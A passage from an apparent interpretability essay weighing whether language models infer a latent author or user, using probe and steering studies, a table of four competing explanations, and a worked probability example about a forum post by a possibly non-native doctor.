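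Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. So the model seems to depend on something along that direction, even though steering along it does not correct the errors. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with those needed to answer the question. Similarly, a chatbot may still use someone's age even if steering fails to make it treat them as older.

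### Four explanations

The fourth premise is the hardest to test because a probe's direction depends on how researchers obtain it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) used 36 pairs of wordings around the same tasks to compute directions for whether a prompt announces a test. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, so they were related but far from interchangeable. The poor transfer from stated to natural cues suggests that directions for a user's age or income may also depend on the wording.

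At least four kinds of mechanism could produce the results on writers:

- *Separate correlations*. The model links "whilst" to "colour" and grandchildren to retirement, with no estimate that connects the links.
- *Register bundles*. The model represents sets of features that occur together in clinical notes or chat messages, but not the person who wrote them.
- *A learned user model*. Later training teaches a chatbot to estimate whatever helps it to answer its user well.
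- *A latent author*. Predicting text teaches the model to estimate who wrote it, and this estimate affects everything that depends on the writer.

A real model may combine several of these, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Cues conflict | Topic changes, writer stays | New kind of cue | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate correlations | Each cue keeps its own effect | Effects survive only where training linked the old words to the new ones | No effect beyond learned word links | Effects present |
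| Register bundles | Registers mix or one wins | Effects last while the register does | Works if it marks a known register | Effects present |
| Learned user model | The chatbot weighs cues that matter for its answer | Estimate lasts through the chat | Works in the user's messages | Effects weak or absent |
| Latent author | One cue can change what another implies | Estimate lasts while the same person writes | Changes all predictions that depend on the attribute | Effects present in many kinds of document |

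When a user's stated gender conflicted with stereotyped topics, the probes' predictions often matched the topics rather than the stated gender. This does not favour the view that the model competently infers an author, but a poor estimate of the user could lead to the same mistake as separate correlations.

The best evidence on changes of topic comes from the likelihood tests of authorship, which still worked, though less well, when researchers controlled for topic. Separate correlations can explain some of this remaining success if an author's texts share favourite words. Register bundles would be a weaker explanation if the tests still worked when the author switched from work emails to bedtime stories.

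Tests with new kinds of cue give mixed support for a shared estimate of the author. Karvonen and Marks used directions for race, derived from other texts, to reduce the effect of college affiliations, as we would expect if the model used a shared estimate. But *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) concludes that models simulating people with several demographic traits draw on only one or two of them. *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) found that models adapted to age more consistently when dialogue conveyed it than when a profile stated it. If both cues led to the same estimate with the same confidence, they should have had similar effects.

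Base models can reproduce many registers, but when Milička and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 3.1, its continuations of some texts clustered around −30 on Biber's first dimension, a strongly informational score. This supports the view that models form bundles of register features in pre-training and that later training partly disrupts them.

Base models can also use information about people. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), models predicted how people from a given group would rate items. Adding a demographic profile improved predictions for 10 of 11 base models but only 5 of 12 instruction-tuned ones, which suggests that this ability doesn't come only from assistant training. But the prompts stated the profiles, so the models did not have to infer anyone's identity.

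### A doctor with imperfect English

A text whose cues interact can separate these explanations better than a text with only one cue. Take this invented forum post:

> Since three days my father has pain in epigastrium. Lipase is normal, so I have excluded pancreatitis.

The grammar suggests that the writer either learned English as a second language or is a native speaker who wrote carelessly or had little schooling. The medical terms suggest a doctor. A native-speaking doctor is unlikely to write "since three days", so the medical terms make it more likely that the writer learned English as a second language.

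Suppose that 10% of the forum's users are doctors and that 20% of both doctors and laypeople are non-native speakers. Such a grammar mistake appears in 60% of posts by non-native speakers, 20% by native-speaking laypeople and 2% by native-speaking doctors. Medical terms appear in half of doctors' posts and 1% of laypeople's, regardless of their first language or grammar. Multiplying these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives:

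| Writer | Before reading | After the mistake | After the mistake and the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native layperson | 72% | 54.2% | 15.5% |
| Non-native layperson | 18% | 40.7% | 11.6% |
| Native doctor | 8% | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| Non-native doctor | 2% | 4.5% | 64.4% |

The mistake raises the probability that the writer is a non-native speaker from 20% to 45%. The medical terms raise it further to 76%, but only because they make the other explanations for the mistake less likely. By themselves they would have left it at 20%, since they have no direct connection to the writer's first language.

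If the model used separate correlations, the medical terms would make words such as "hospital" more probable, and the grammar mistake would make further mistakes more probable. Neither would change what the other implied about the writer's first language, so that estimate would stay at 45%. A chatbot might add technical detail because of the medical terms and simplify its explanation because of the grammar, producing an answer somewhere in between. With an integrated estimate of the writer, it would tend to give a technical answer in plain sentences.

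Researchers could measure the interaction with the log odds L that the writer is a non-native speaker:

interaction = L(both) − L(mistake) − L(terms) + L(neither)

In the example, this is 1.15 + 0.19 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 1.34. L(neither) is the value before either cue appears. If the cues had independent effects, the interaction would be zero.

Researchers would need to test many combinations of cues, including rare ones, because a positive result for one pair could mean only that the model had learned that particular combination. They could also replace the medical terms with equally rare words about fishing, which are weak evidence of schooling and should not change the model's interpretation of the grammar in the same way.

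The missing "the" could also be a matter of register, because clinical notes often omit it. A model that bundles features by register might treat "in epigastrium" as normal shorthand. It should then continue with abbreviations, whereas a model that has inferred a non-native doctor should produce other features of second-language English. The phrase "since three days" helps to distinguish the two explanations, because it is unusual even in clinical notes.

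Race and gender cues have roughly additive internal effects when a model recommends films, but this does not show whether the model infers an author or relies on separate correlations for each cue. Separate correlations would produce additive effects, but a latent author could too, because a user's race does not explain away evidence of their gender.

### Whether a user model is about an author

Most steering experiments on personal attributes used chatbots. A base model that continues Hale's letter must predict Hale's next words, so Hale's age and habits are directly relevant. A chatbot that receives the letter must write a reply as the Assistant, so the Assistant is the author of the text it produces, and Hale is the person addressed.

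A chatbot could learn in assistant training which answers suit which users, just as a doctor can learn to recognise anxious patients without learning to write like them. Sceptics therefore have a good reason not to treat a user model as evidence of author inference. Eight of the 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues studied concern matters such as the user's intent and the interaction itself. The writer of an encyclopedia article usually has no request for an AI to interpret, so pre-training on such articles would not obviously teach a model to estimate attributes like these.

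Pre-training data includes letters, interviews and forum threads in which one person answers another. Estimating who asked the question, as well as who is replying, helps a base model predict the answer. Andreas's claim covers other agents mentioned in a text, so it does not restrict such inferences to the current author. Later training starts with the base model's parameters and could reuse these estimates. The overlap between users and third parties in *Slot Machines* gives this some support, but only for stated traits.

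So far, evidence that chatbots model their users supports the broad claim that they represent people more strongly than it supports the claim that they infer a latent author. The case for an author would be stronger if a base model used the same representation to continue someone's text. Researchers could derive a direction for age from a base model that continues essays by young and old writers, then test it in the chatbot trained from that model. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* has a useful design for separating the effects of training and format. It compares a base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat format.

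Researchers could also keep the earlier conversation unchanged and ask the chatbot to write the user's next message, so that the user is the author of the predicted text. If steering along the age direction changes both the style of that message and the advice in the Assistant's answer, the model probably uses one representation for both tasks. If steering changes only the advice, the direction has more to do with answering the user than with predicting how the user writes.
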